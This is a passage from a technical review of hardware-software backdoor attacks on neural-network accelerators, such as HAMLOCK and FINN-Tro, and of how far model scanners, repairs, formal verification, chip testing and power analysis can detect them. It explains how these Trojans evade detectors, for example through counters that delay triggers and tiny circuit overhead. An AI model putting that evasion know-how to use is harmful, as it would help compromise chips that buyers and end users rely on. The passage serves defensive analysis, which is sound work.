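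TED and IBD-PSC, both from 2024, also need access to the model's internals. TED compares a picture's activations at each layer with those of clean pictures from different classes. An ordinary stop sign should stay close to other stop signs, while one that activates a backdoor starts close to them and moves towards the speed-limit signs in later layers. IBD-PSC enlarges the parameters of some batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations, and checks how the prediction changes. Predictions caused by a backdoor tend to stay the same with high confidence, while ordinary predictions become less stable.

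### HAMLOCK's test results

Amgain and colleagues tested whether these detectors would find their joint attack, HAMLOCK, in which a few edited neurons signal to a circuit that changes the logits. They compared it with DFBA, a 2024 model-only backdoor that an attacker builds without training data by editing neurons in every layer. They gave Neural Cleanse, MNTD, TED and IBD-PSC full access to the model but not to the altered chip.

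Neural Cleanse and MNTD detected HAMLOCK in 0% of trials on every dataset and network. They also never detected DFBA, even though its weights contain a complete backdoor. The experiment therefore cannot show that these two scanners missed HAMLOCK because the attack is split between hardware and software.

Neural Cleanse should, in principle, miss HAMLOCK, because it looks for a sticker that forces a class, and the edited model on its own still classifies a picture with HAMLOCK's sticker correctly. The case that HAMLOCK evades MNTD is weaker, because a defender could train a classifier on networks with HAMLOCK's edits, and that classifier might learn to recognise them from the weights. Amgain and colleagues did not try this.

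TED and IBD-PSC give a much clearer comparison because they detected DFBA well. The ranges below cover the three versions of HAMLOCK and, except on MNIST, two network designs.

| Dataset | TED on HAMLOCK (AUC) | TED on DFBA (AUC) | IBD-PSC on HAMLOCK (AUC) | IBD-PSC on DFBA (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.49–0.51 | 0.93 | Not run | Not run |
| GTSRB | 0.47–0.51 | 0.99 | 0.49–0.50 | 0.99 |
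| CIFAR-10 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.89–0.93 | 0.48–0.50 | 0.98–0.99 |
| ImageNet | Not run | Not run | 0.47–0.49 | 0.99–1.0 |

According to the paper's text, the detectors caught at most 12.4% of triggered pictures, but its results table lists 26.6% for IBD-PSC on the three-neuron version with CIFAR-10. That result is no better than guessing, because IBD-PSC also flagged 27.5% of ordinary pictures in the same test.

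TED and IBD-PSC fail for a similar reason. HAMLOCK's sticker strongly changes the activations of up to three neurons, but the rest of the network still processes a stop sign as a stop sign. TED therefore detects no move towards another class, and the correct prediction that IBD-PSC tests behaves like any other.

In a theoretical analysis, a TrojAI team at Indiana University Bloomington measured the distance between a backdoored model and a clean one by the extra probability the backdoored model gives to certain answers. In the ideal case, where the two models differ only on triggered inputs, this distance comes entirely from those inputs. In a strict joint attack, the model alone gives triggered inputs their normal answers, so the distance is close to zero. A better test of the model's answers could use the remaining side effects, such as HAMLOCK's loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures, but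 it could not find the backdoor's effect on triggered pictures, because the model alone has none.

The other joint attacks avoid the scanners in different ways. Warnecke and colleagues leave the model file unchanged, so the scanned model is clean. The Hu-Fu attack by Li and colleagues puts the fault in the weights, but it makes the model misclassify ordinary photographs, so there is no sticker for Neural Cleanse to reconstruct or for STRIP to find.

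Software attacks had already shown that scanners can miss a backdoor while it is dormant. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes a backdoor that becomes active only after quantisation. Neural Cleanse gave the full-precision model an anomaly index below 2 whenever the scanner was stable. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* reports a similar problem with backdoors that compression activates. In all 36 settings, Neural Cleanse distinguished those models from clean ones less well than it did ordinary backdoored models, and its AUC was above 0.7 in only seven.

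A buyer can deal with these attacks by scanning the model after converting it to its final form. With HAMLOCK, the final step happens in the circuit, so the buyer would have to test the chip and model together.

### Testing the active chip

Amgain and colleagues ran two backdoor detectors, STRIP and the newer BBCaL, on the model alone and on the complete system with the hardware Trojan active. Both detectors need only inputs and outputs.

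| What the detector examined | STRIP (AUC) | BBCaL (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| HAMLOCK, model alone | 0.47–0.60 | 0.49–0.58 |
| HAMLOCK, with the altered chip | 0.45–0.52 | 0.37–0.60 |
| DFBA, model alone | 0.48–0.63 | 0.40–0.50 |

BBCaL sometimes flagged most of the triggered images, but it flagged ordinary ones at about the same rate. On ImageNet, for example, it flagged 78.75% of the images that activated the three-neuron Trojan and 76.55% of those that did not.

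These results show little about joint attacks in particular, because both detectors also mostly missed DFBA. Testing a backdoor that STRIP is known to catch would have better shown whether moving half of the attack into the chip affects detection.

STRIP may have missed both attacks because mixing a triggered picture with another one fades the sticker. HAMLOCK's circuit acts only if an activation exceeds a threshold, and DFBA's backdoor starts with a first-layer neuron that responds to a particular pattern. If the faded sticker is too weak to activate either of them, the mixtures would get predictions as varied as those for mixtures of ordinary pictures. Amgain and colleagues did not test this explanation.

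#### Could a buyer reconstruct the sticker from the chip?

STRIP and BBCaL check pictures that a user already has. A buyer who wants to find the sticker before anyone uses it needs a search like Neural Cleanse's, but that search relies on gradients, which the chip does not provide. A query-only version could estimate them by making many small changes to a sticker and recording how the chip's scores change. Query-only scanning already exists for language models, and BAIT's tests included three OpenAI models accessible only through the company's interface.

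Amgain and colleagues did not try such a search on the active chip. Warnecke and colleagues wrote that there were not yet suitable methods for finding backdoors by testing hardware and software together.

HAMLOCK would make this search difficult. Until a sticker is close enough to the right one to pass every threshold, the chip's scores are the same as the model's, so they don't show whether the search is getting closer. Guessing is slow because, even if each colour value can only be its minimum or maximum, a three-by-three colour patch has 2²⁷ (about 134 million) possible versions for each position in the picture.

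A buyer who has the edited model file could narrow the search considerably. The buyer could use the weights of each type of first-layer neuron to work out which small patch activates it most, then test that patch in every position on the chip's input pictures. VGG-16, one of the networks Amgain and colleagues tested, has 64 types of neuron in its first layer, and a three-by-three patch fits into a 32-by-32 picture in 900 positions. Testing every combination would take 57,600 pictures, which an accelerator could process in minutes.

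This method should expose the simplest version of HAMLOCK, which monitors one neuron in the first layer. It would probably miss the three-neuron version, since a single patch would have to activate all three neurons, and it would fail if the circuit also required a second sticker or a certain date. If the vendor edited the model after receiving it from the customer, the customer could not use the method because they would have only the clean file.

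The weight-swapping chip of Warnecke and colleagues looks easier to scan for backdoors. Once the substitute weights are loaded, the chip behaves from the outside like an ordinary backdoored model. Its scores change gradually as a sticker becomes more like the trigger, so a query-only search could use those changes to look for the trigger. STRIP might also work better on this chip than it did on HAMLOCK.

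### Repairing a model without finding the backdoor

An owner can also try to clean a model without knowing whether it has a backdoor. Fine-tuning continues training on clean pictures to try to remove the network's response to the trigger. Fine-pruning first removes neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures, since some backdoors rely on neurons that the normal task does not use, and then fine-tunes the remaining network.

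Neither worked against HAMLOCK. The single-neuron versions still had a 100% success rate on the altered chip after every repair. The paper's text reports the same for all settings, but its results table shows rates between 89.5% and 100% for the three-neuron version. The lowest came from an ImageNet test in which Amgain and colleagues gave the defender pictures with the actual sticker. Another pruning method, CLP, reduced accuracy on ImageNet by 8 to 17 percentage points and left the success rate at 92.6% or higher.

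TrojAI's measure for repairs, called fidelity, shows how little they achieved:

fidelity = (*S*₀ − *S*₁)/*S*₀ × *A*₁/*A*₀

Here *S*₀ and *S*₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and *A*₀ and *A*₁ are the accuracies on clean pictures. The most effective repair of HAMLOCK by this measure was fine-tuning one of the three-neuron models on ImageNet. The success rate fell from 97.0% to 90.0% while accuracy stayed at 64.8%, which gives a fidelity of 0.07. On the ordinary backdoors in TrojAI's image-classification round, simple weight pruning scored 0.52. Another method learns from many backdoored networks how to correct a model's activations, and its best version scored at least 0.94.

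Fine-tuning fails because it changes weights in response to errors. The edited model makes no error on a picture of a stop sign with HAMLOCK's sticker, so even training on that picture with the right label will probably do little to change the neuron that signals to the circuit.

Before testing the single-neuron attack against pruning, Amgain and colleagues adjusted it so that its neuron would also activate on clean pictures, since pruning would otherwise have removed the neuron easily. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that HAMLOCK gets past existing defences without any adaptation. Pruning takes few resources, and it would stop an attacker who did not expect it.

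More drastic repairs might do better. SEAM, which did well in TrojAI, retrains a network on clean pictures with random labels until it loses both the backdoor and the ability to do its task, then restores that ability with a small set of correctly labeled pictures. ETF-FT replaces the last layer's weights with fixed ones and retrains the rest. It is unknown whether either method would disturb HAMLOCK's neurons. ETF-FT is especially uncertain because the neuron used in HAMLOCK's single-neuron version is at the other end of the network from the layer ETF-FT replaces.

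The safest repair would be to train a new network from random weights to reproduce the old one's outputs on clean images. Nothing in this training would push the new network to develop the same signal in the neurons that the circuit monitors. This takes far more data and computing power than fine-tuning, and it does not help if the vendor edits the model afterwards.

Repair is uncertain even for ordinary backdoors. TrojAI's final assessment was that nobody can yet remove one and be sure that nothing remains.

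### Putting a detector in the accelerator

Warnecke and colleagues suggest that monitoring activations during use may help, but warn that the extra work would defeat the purpose of hardware acceleration. *Combinatorial Lock for Trojan-Resilient AI Engines via Hash-Assisted Spectral Filtering* (2026) describes a detector that is simple enough to run on the chip. It turns the activations for each input into a short string of bits and counts how many bits differ between this signature and stored ones.

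It reduced the average attack success rate of backdoors with several triggers to 1.9%, with a clean accuracy of 97.8%. It needed 4 to 22 kilobytes of storage and made inference 19% to 20% slower. That delay is considerable for a camera that has to react quickly, but much smaller than the delay from running the whole model twice.

HAMLOCK would be hard for this kind of detector to catch. Only one to three activations among many thousands would be unusual, so the signature might differ in very few bits or none. A monitor that recorded each neuron's normal range would have a better chance, but it would need more memory and more comparisons.

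Both designs also depend on the vendor being honest. A vendor that adds a Trojan to the accelerator could make the monitor ignore it, so the owner would need a monitor from another supplier or some way to check the circuit itself.

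## Verifying the chip design before manufacture

A scan of the model cannot show what an altered circuit will do, so a defender also has to examine the chip. Before manufacture, the chip exists only as files. Engineers describe its behaviour in circuit code, and software translates the code into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the wires between them. More software then turns the netlist into a layout for the foundry or, for an FPGA, a configuration file.

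The design files contain any Trojan that a designer, block supplier or compiler has added, but not one that the foundry adds later. Nahiyan, Sadi and colleagues (2018) note in *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* that only tests on finished chips can find a foundry's Trojans.

| Method | What goes in | What a pass proves | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
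| Simulation | The design and some test inputs | The outputs are right for those inputs, in that order | Correct outputs for comparison |
| Equivalence checking | The design and a reference | Both give the same outputs for every input, often only over a limited number of clock cycles | A trusted reference |
| Comparing the design with itself | The design | Earlier inputs cannot change later results | An accelerator that should treat each input separately |
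| Information-flow tracking | The design and rules about where data may go | No data breaks the rules | An engineer who knows the design well enough to write the rules |
| FANCI | The design | Every wire has at least a minimum influence on the signals it feeds | A suitable minimum |
| Graph classifier | The design and many labelled examples | Nothing; the design merely resembles the clean examples | Examples of similar Trojans |

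### Simulation and the FINN-Tro attack

Chip designers use "verification" for both simulation and mathematical proof. *Generation of Compiler Backends from Formal Models of Hardware* (2024) distinguishes the two because simulation usually covers only a sample of the possible inputs. The FINN compiler relies on simulation. According to its documentation page *Functional Verification*, users can simulate the model in Python, the generated C++ code, and finally the circuit, either layer by layer or as a whole.

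FINN-Tro (Ahmed et al., September 2026) evades these checks because FINN runs them with a single input and resets the circuit each time, so the Trojan's counter never gets past the first inference. The attacker is a rogue developer or anyone else who controls part of the compiler, and does not need the customer's model or the training data.

Ahmed and colleagues built six versions of the Trojan, each acting either on every fifth picture or on every picture from the fifth onward. Without the Trojan, accuracy was 92.96% on MNIST and 84.19% on CIFAR-10.

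| Change to the logits | Accuracy when every fifth picture is affected (MNIST / CIFAR-10) | Accuracy when all pictures from the fifth are affected (MNIST / CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the logit of class 3 | 76.20% / 69.80% | 10.12% / 10.00% |
| Swaps the logits of two classes | 89.67% / 81.38% | 74.74% / 68.97% |
| Lowers the logit of class 3 | 91.43% / 83.29% | 84.33% / 78.84% |

The Trojan reduced speed by at most 3.5%. It needed up to 6.7% more of the FPGA's basic logic elements for the small MNIST network and up to 2.5% more for the CIFAR-10 network.

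A tester could expose all six versions by running 100 varied pictures in a row, without a reset, and comparing every logit with the software model's. The logits for the first four pictures would match. From the fifth picture on, some logits would be too high or too low, or two would be swapped. The pictures need to vary because the version that lowers a logit cannot take it below zero, so it has no effect on a logit that is already zero.

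This test works only because the published count is so small. Ahmed and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose a larger one with almost no extra hardware. Counting to five takes three bits, and counting to a billion takes 30. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second would reach a billion in just over a year. The test board, which processed 1,995 CIFAR-10 pictures a second, would need almost six days of continuous testing. A simulator that processed one picture a second would need about 32 years.

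Comparing generated code is a better way to detect this particular attack than waiting. Because FINN is open source, a customer could compile the same model with a clean copy of the compiler, using the same version and settings, and check the two outputs for differences. The counter would appear only in the output of the compromised compiler.

Simulation also misses triggers that depend on rare inputs. In *Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network*, Chen, Huang and colleagues added Trojans to a circuit that reads handwritten digits. Each Trojan activates only after a particular sequence of inputs followed by a set number of clock cycles. Seven days of simulation with randomly chosen images did not activate them. When the researchers activated them on purpose, the most damaging one reduced accuracy from 99.64% to 6.32%.

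### Proving that two designs match

Equivalence checking covers every possible input without running them one by one. The checker connects the reference *R* and the design *D* to the same input *x* and asks a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, for an *x* such that

*R*(*x*) ≠ *D*(*x*)

If the solver proves that no input makes the two designs produce different outputs, the designs match. Otherwise it returns such an input, which the engineer can use to locate the mismatch.

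Commercial tools routinely compare circuit code with a netlist in this way. In *EquivFusion*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to accept a model written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, as the reference. They tested it on the sum *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂, where each variable is an 8-bit number, giving about 4.3 billion possible inputs. With an 8-bit output, the solver proved that the netlist matched the PyTorch version. With a 32-bit output, it found a mismatch in how the circuit handled the signs of intermediate results.

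Such a check would in principle detect HAMLOCK, the attack by Amgain and colleagues, even if the customer's only reference were the edited model. On its own, that model correctly classifies a picture with the sticker, but the altered circuit does not. The solver's counterexample would contain a pattern that activates the Trojan. The difficulty is that the solver would have to reason about a network with millions of weights instead of two multiplications.

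Zhu and colleagues' method also covers only a limited number of clock cycles. To check a circuit with memory, they copy its logic once for each cycle and connect the copies in a row, so they miss any Trojan that acts after the last copied cycle. In Ahmed and colleagues' CIFAR-10 design, one picture takes about 50,000 cycles at the board's speed, so catching a Trojan that waits for just five pictures would require about 250,000 copies.

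Nahiyan and colleagues demonstrated this limit with a related method, which checks a design against a written rule instead of a reference. A commercial tool easily found a Trojan that was triggered by four particular messages in an encryption circuit. The researchers then added a 20-bit counter, which delayed the Trojan by about a million more cycles and increased the circuit's area by 0.4%, and the tool no longer found it. Earlier work had suggested resetting the chip before it ran longer than the tool could check, but the researchers built their counter from standard parts that the reset signal doesn't affect.

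### Comparing a design with itself

A defender can look for long counters without a trusted reference or a long simulation. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compares two copies of the same suspicious design. The method is for accelerators whose result for one input should not depend on the inputs before or after it. This is true of most image classifiers, but not of networks that retain information from earlier video frames.

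The two copies receive the same input *x*, but the solver may choose any stored values *s*₁ and *s*₂ for them to start with. The aim is to prove that

*D*(*s*₁, *x*) = *D*(*s*₂, *x*)  for all *s*₁, *s*₂ and *x*

With FINN-Tro, the solver could set the counter to four in one copy and zero in the other. The next picture would then produce different logits, and the proof would fail. A counter that had to reach a billion would be no harder to find, because the solver can start it one step short of a billion.

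Duque Antón and colleagues split the proof into steps of one clock cycle, each taking one to three seconds. They found all 28 Trojans in a set of encryption circuits, one of them through an extra check for signals that the proof does not cover. The method also raised two false alarms, both easy to resolve.

Nobody seems to have tried the method on a neural-network accelerator. An engineer would have to adapt it by requiring both copies to hold the same weights, since these are also stored values. If the weight-swapping Trojan of Warnecke and colleagues kept its substitute weights in separate registers, the solver could then compare a copy whose Trojan is loaded with one whose Trojan is empty and report the difference.

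The basic version of HAMLOCK would pass this check because its circuit responds only to the current picture, so it acts in both copies or in neither. A version that uses a counter to delay its trigger should fail. Adding the counter therefore makes HAMLOCK easier to find with this check, though harder to find by testing.

### Tracking where data can go

Information-flow tracking attaches a label to chosen data and follows it through the circuit. In the version that works on individual gates, every bit has a second bit that shows whether labelled data can affect it. For an AND gate with inputs *a* and *b* and labels *t*ₐ and *t*_b, the output's label is

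*t*_out = (*t*ₐ AND *b*) OR (*t*_b AND *a*) OR (*t*ₐ AND *t*_b)

If *a* has a label and *b* is an unlabelled zero, the output is zero whatever *a* is, so the output gets no label. An engineer writes rules about where labels may go, such as "the secret key must not reach this pin", and a tool checks whether the circuit can break them.

The method is limited by its rules. Nahiyan and colleagues note that the key in an encryption chip is supposed to affect the encrypted output, so the method cannot recognise a Trojan that leaks the key through that output. This problem is worse in neural networks, because nearly every pixel and early activation is supposed to affect every logit. HAMLOCK's link from an early neuron to a logit would therefore not break a simple rule.

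Rules about the route that weights take through the chip are more useful. Chen and colleagues required every weight used in a calculation to come from the weight memory, and every weight that left the memory to pass through the calculation unit. A commercial tool used such rules to find all their Trojans, including those that a week of simulation had missed, in 0.3 seconds on average. Engineers first had to write the rules by hand from the specification.

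The rule about the weight memory should also expose Warnecke and colleagues' Trojan if the Trojan keeps its substitute weights in its own storage. For HAMLOCK, an engineer could require early activations to reach the logits only through the layers in between. This rule is easy to state for a FINN accelerator, which has separate circuits for each layer, but much harder to state for the DPU that Warnecke and colleagues attacked, because the same compute engine handles every layer.

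### Searching for wires that hardly matter

FANCI, a method from 2013, needs neither a reference nor rules. *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust* (2018) explains that it estimates how much each input wire of a small piece of logic affects the output. FANCI uses a sample of input combinations to estimate the share of all possible combinations for which flipping the wire changes the output, and flags wires for which this share is very small.

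In an AND gate with two inputs, each wire has an influence of 1/2. In a trigger circuit that compares 32 wires with a secret value, flipping one wire changes the output only when the other 31 already match. Its influence is 1/2³¹, or about one in two billion, so FANCI would flag the wire.

FANCI flags wires whose influence falls below a threshold. A high threshold produces many false alarms, while a low one misses Trojans. DeTrust, an attack method designed to evade FANCI, keeps each wire's influence above the threshold.

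HAMLOCK would probably evade FANCI without any such effort. Its single-neuron version can read just one sign bit, which is 1 in half of all input combinations, and FANCI treats these combinations as equally likely. In use, the bit almost never takes the value that activates the Trojan because of the edited weights and the pictures, but FANCI examines neither. Splitting the attack between model and chip would therefore defeat FANCI for much the same reason that it defeats model scanners.

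### Classifying circuit graphs

Machine-learning classifiers try to learn what Trojans look like from examples. Thorat, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *TROJAN-GUARD*, convert circuit code into a graph whose nodes are signals and operations and whose edges show which of them depend on each other. A graph neural network then updates the description of each node by combining it with those of its neighbours. In the best-performing version, one round of this is

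*H*′ = σ(*Â* *H* *W*)

where *H* contains the descriptions, *Â* records which nodes are connected, *W* contains learned weights, and σ is a simple function. After two rounds, the network classifies the whole design as clean or Trojaned.

The classifier had a precision of 98.66% (the share of flagged designs that contained a Trojan) and a recall of 92.30% (the share of Trojaned designs that it flagged). More rounds lowered both, and with five rounds precision was 84.8% and recall was 70.7%.

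The high precision depends heavily on the dataset, in which 40 of the 51 designs had a Trojan. If π is the share of designs with a Trojan, *R* the recall and *F* the share of clean designs that the classifier wrongly flags, then

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*)

Setting π to 40/51 gives an *F* of about 4.6%. Suppose that *R* and *F* stay the same but only one design in 1,000 has a Trojan. Among 100,000 designs, the classifier would flag 92 of the 100 Trojaned ones and about 4,550 clean ones, so precision would fall to 2%.

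With only 11 clean designs tested, the true false-alarm rate could be much higher or lower than the measured rate. Even a classifier that made no mistakes on all 11 could plausibly have a false-alarm rate of up to 24%, the upper limit at 95% confidence.

Real chips are also much larger than the encryption circuits in Thorat and colleagues' dataset, which have about 21,000 nodes. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) describes test cases with up to 1.78 million nodes, including harmless structures that resemble Trojans. Leading graph classifiers failed to find the real Trojans. One reason is that such large graphs often have to be sampled or cut into pieces, which can break the long path between a trigger circuit and its payload circuit. HAMLOCK has a path of this kind, from an early neuron to a logit, and its circuits took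 up about 0.003% of the area of a ResNet-18 accelerator.

### When the defender has no trusted design

How much these methods help depends on the source of the attack. If the compiler is malicious, as in FINN-Tro, the customer still has the model as a reference and can check the result with a different tool. If the supplier of a ready-made accelerator is malicious, the buyer often has only an encrypted file and cannot run any of the checks.

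A supplier that provides readable circuit code may also provide the specification. It could list the Trojan's behaviour in the specification as an ordinary feature, or supply a reference design with the same Trojan. An equivalence checker would then correctly report a match. FANCI and the comparison of two copies avoid this problem because they need no reference, but both would probably miss the basic version of HAMLOCK.

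The buyer gains even less if the supplier does the checking, since a dishonest supplier can report a pass regardless of the result. Some solvers produce a proof that anyone can check with a small independent program, so the buyer would not need to trust the supplier's solver. The buyer would still need the circuit files, a specification from someone other than the supplier, and evidence that the foundry made the chip from those files. An independent laboratory could do the checking, but only if the supplier gave it the same access.

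### Checking the model and the circuit together

The HAMLOCK paper suggests a defence called "hardware-software co-verification", in which chip-design tools would compare the compiled model's path through the accelerator with the chip's layout. The comparison would reveal a wire from an early neuron to a logit that has no counterpart in the model. Amgain and colleagues propose this as future research and planned to discuss it with tool vendors such as Synopsys and Cadence.

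Nobody appears to have built such a tool, although partial versions of most of the steps it would need now exist. The closest is Bolt, which Gaonkar, He and colleagues presented in *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (September 2026). When a compiler replaces part of a network with commands for an accelerator, Bolt checks that the commands produce the same result as the original calculation. To do this, it matches the loops in the software with those in the hardware, works out where each number sits in the chip's memory, and passes the remaining conditions to a solver.

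Bolt verified four of six operations at the size that real hardware uses. One of the other two was a linear layer, which multiplies its inputs by weights and adds biases. Verifying a small version took seven minutes and a larger one about five hours, but the full-size version exceeded the six-hour limit. An engineer also had to make 29 changes to the software description and supply 25 facts about the loops.

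Bolt's main limitation for finding Trojans is that it checks the commands against a formal description of the accelerator, not against the circuit. Its proof would not reveal a Trojan that is in the circuit but missing from the description. *TensorLift* (2026) could help address this limitation because it derives a description of what an accelerator's instructions do from the circuit code and proves that the two agree. According to Gaonkar and colleagues, those proofs cover only some parts of the hardware and leave out the compiler's mapping.

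Existing commercial tools could cover the remaining steps, from circuit code to netlist and from netlist to layout. A full co-verification tool would have to connect all these steps for an entire network, including the links between layers, where HAMLOCK hides. Both Bolt and *TensorLift* are meant for honest engineers who want correct compilers, and it is unclear how well they would work against a designer trying to deceive them.

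## Testing and imaging finished chips

A defender who distrusts the foundry also has to examine the finished chip. They can feed it inputs to try to trigger a Trojan (logic testing), measure side channels such as power use, or take the chip apart and photograph the circuit.

### Trying to activate the Trojan

Suppose each test has a probability *p* of activating the Trojan, whatever happened in the tests before it. The chance that at least one of *N* tests activates it is

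1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

For this to reach 95%, a tester needs

*N* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

If *p* is one in a billion, that means three billion tests. The board on which Ahmed and colleagues ran FINN-Tro processed 1,995 small images a second, so it would need about 17 days. A laboratory could spend that long on one sample, but a production line that tested every chip for ten seconds would have only a 0.002% chance of activating the Trojan in a given chip. If the Trojan required two unrelated patterns, each with a probability of one in a billion, the same board would need about 48 million years.

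The value of *p* depends on the tests as well as the Trojan. HAMLOCK's attacker sets the threshold so that ordinary pictures stay below it, so testing with a billion road photographs may be no more likely to trigger the Trojan than testing with a thousand. In the chip that Warnecke and colleagues altered, *p* is zero for every picture until someone loads the substitute weights.

#### Aiming at rare signals

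Testers can improve their chances by targeting signals inside the chip that rarely take a certain value, since attackers tend to build trigger circuits from these. In *DETERRENT*, Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues (2022) describe a design with 150 rare signals, which gives an attacker about 20 million ways to choose four for a trigger circuit. A tester needs fewer than 20 million inputs to cover these combinations because one input can set many signals to their rare values at once.

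Their method trains a program by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to collect sets of rare signals that can all take their rare values at once. The reward is the square of the number of signals collected, which favours large sets. A solver then finds an input for each set that produces those values. The resulting tests activated 95.75% of the trigger conditions the researchers tried, with 169 times fewer inputs than earlier methods. An older method, MERO, activated 0.2% of them on a MIPS processor.

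Gohil and colleagues assume that the tester has a clean netlist and full scan access, which is a test mode for setting and reading the chip's internal registers directly. An honest designer who uses a dishonest foundry has both, but a buyer of a finished accelerator usually has neither.

Scan access could make HAMLOCK much easier to activate than Amgain and colleagues suggest, because it lets a tester write values directly to the registers. They argue that logic testing fails because a tester would have to try countless inputs to produce the rare internal state, which is true when the inputs are images. A random register value would pass the simplest version's check of one sign bit half the time. In the three-neuron version, if each activation had to be at least 32, for example, random exponents would pass all three comparisons about 11% of the time. Once the check passed, the altered chip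 would produce a different logit from the one the clean netlist predicts.

Nobody appears to have tried this on HAMLOCK. It would fail if the accelerator stored its activations in memory blocks that the scan mode does not reach, or if the Trojan switched itself off during scan tests.

#### Testing without the design

In *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) look for Trojans in processors whose design the buyer cannot see. They take an open-source processor with the same or a similar instruction set and identify events that rarely happen in it, such as an unusual combination of memory errors. A language model writes programs to cause those events and revises the ones that fail. When programs developed on one processor were run on two others, they activated over 80% of the trigger conditions based on the rarest 5% of events in those processors.

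This works because processors that run the same instructions tend to share the same rare events. Neural accelerators have less in common, and FINN builds a different circuit for every model. HAMLOCK's rare event also comes from edited weights and a secret sticker, so studying another accelerator would not reveal it.

### Looking for extra power use

A Trojan uses some power even before it is triggered, and its gates can slow the signals that pass through them. Side-channel testing looks for these effects by comparing the suspect chip with a trusted one. This comparison is difficult because no factory makes every transistor exactly alike, so even two clean chips of the same design differ.

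Let Δ be the power that the Trojan adds, σ the standard deviation of power use among clean chips, σₙ the noise in one measurement, and *n* the number of measurements. How clearly the altered chip stands out depends on

*d* = Δ / √(σ² + σₙ²/*n*)

Repeating the measurement reduces the noise but not the manufacturing variation, σ. If power use follows a normal distribution, the AUC is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value.

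#### How much HAMLOCK adds

Amgain and colleagues estimated the area and power HAMLOCK would need in three accelerators. In each pair of values, the first is for the one-neuron version and the second is for the three-neuron version.

| Accelerator for | Original area (µm²) | Trojan's area (µm²) | Extra area | Original power (mW) | Extra power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 95,044 | 71.30 / 99.96 | 0.08% / 0.10% | 0.70 | 1.14% / 3.39% |
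| LeNet | 157,554 | 71.30 / 99.96 | 0.05% / 0.06% | 51.60 | 0.02% / 0.05% |
| ResNet-18 | 2,840,087 | 71.30 / 99.96 | below 0.01% | 186.70 | below 0.01% / 0.01% |

The larger Trojan would fit in a square with sides of 10 micrometres, while the ResNet-18 accelerator would need one with sides of about 1.7 millimetres. The percentages differ so much because the Trojan is the same size in each accelerator, but the accelerators themselves vary in size. The VGG-16 accelerator is the smallest of the three, even though VGG-16 is a large network, because the design reuses its arithmetic units for many calculations.

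These are synthesis estimates based on a 45-nanometre cell library. The table is captioned as the overhead of trigger circuits, so the estimates may leave out the payload circuit. Amgain and colleagues did not run any hardware detection tests. They call the Trojan "undetectable" because it is small compared with normal differences between chips, and they note that side-channel tests often need special sensors on the chip.

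That inference is much stronger for some designs than for others. If clean chips vary by 5%, the three-neuron Trojan in the VGG-16 accelerator gives a *d* of 0.68 and an AUC of 0.68, which is better than guessing but of little practical use. If the chips vary by only 1%, the AUC rises to 0.99. For ResNet-18, the AUC is about 0.50 in both cases. A test that measured only one region of the chip could do better, because the Trojan would account for a larger share of that region's power.

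The HAMLOCK design also met its timing target in synthesis, so the chip can run at its intended clock speed. The Trojan may still add some delay, and a precise test might detect a slower path to one logit, but again only if the difference exceeded the normal variation.

#### Comparing a chip with itself

Manufacturing variation matters less if the tester compares a chip's power use with earlier measurements of the same chip. This could work well against Hu-Fu. If the arithmetic units are idle for the weights that its switch cancels (four of every nine in the first design), power use should fall noticeably when the attack begins.

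The test would be harder with Warnecke and colleagues' Trojan, which replaces 30 weights without changing the number of multiplications. With HAMLOCK, the tester has no clean period to compare with, because the trigger circuit monitors the chosen neurons from the first day.

### Learning from power traces

A machine-learning detector can examine how a chip's power use changes from moment to moment instead of comparing averages. Two papers from California State University, Long Beach, published in July 2026, report that such detectors can find dormant Trojans, but neither includes tests on a neural accelerator.

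Senevirathne, Vishwakarma and Rezaei (2026), in *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations*, trained a network on clean circuits to predict the next power reading from the previous 50. The predictions should be less accurate if a circuit contains a Trojan. The detector averages the squared errors and flags the circuit when the average exceeds a threshold. The researchers set this threshold using examples of both clean and altered circuits.

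Their data came from an encryption circuit and a serial-port circuit on FPGA boards. The Trojans covered 0.29% to 4.46% of the circuit. Relative to circuit size, even the smallest was about three times as large as HAMLOCK's Trojan in the VGG-16 accelerator and more than 80 times as large as the one in the ResNet-18 accelerator. Warnecke and colleagues' Trojan, at 0.24%, is closer in size to the smallest of these.

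Senevirathne and colleagues added random noise to clean power traces, as a stand-in for a dormant Trojan, to find the weakest signal their detector could detect. Accuracy was 55.7% when the noise was 1% of peak power, 80.2% at 3% and 92.2% at 5%. They warn that Trojans below 3% may go undetected. Only the three-neuron HAMLOCK in the VGG-16 accelerator exceeds that figure, at 3.39%, but this is a share of estimated total power, not peak power. A real Trojan may also be easier or harder to recognise than random noise, because its activity follows the circuit's timing.

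*PATCH-FFT* (Senevirathne and Rezaei, 2026) looks for that rhythm. It converts each trace into a frequency spectrum, cuts the spectrum into 79 pieces and feeds them to a transformer, a type of neural network that can relate distant parts of a sequence. For eight Trojans in an encryption circuit, average accuracy was 89.56% while the Trojans were dormant and 92.31% while they were active.

Accuracy depended strongly on the Trojan's design. It was 100% for a dormant Trojan with a constantly running counter, which produces sharp peaks in the spectrum, but 77.3% for one that only leaked a little extra current. The basic HAMLOCK would probably be one of the harder cases, because it has no such counter and its few comparisons happen alongside the accelerator's own much larger activity.

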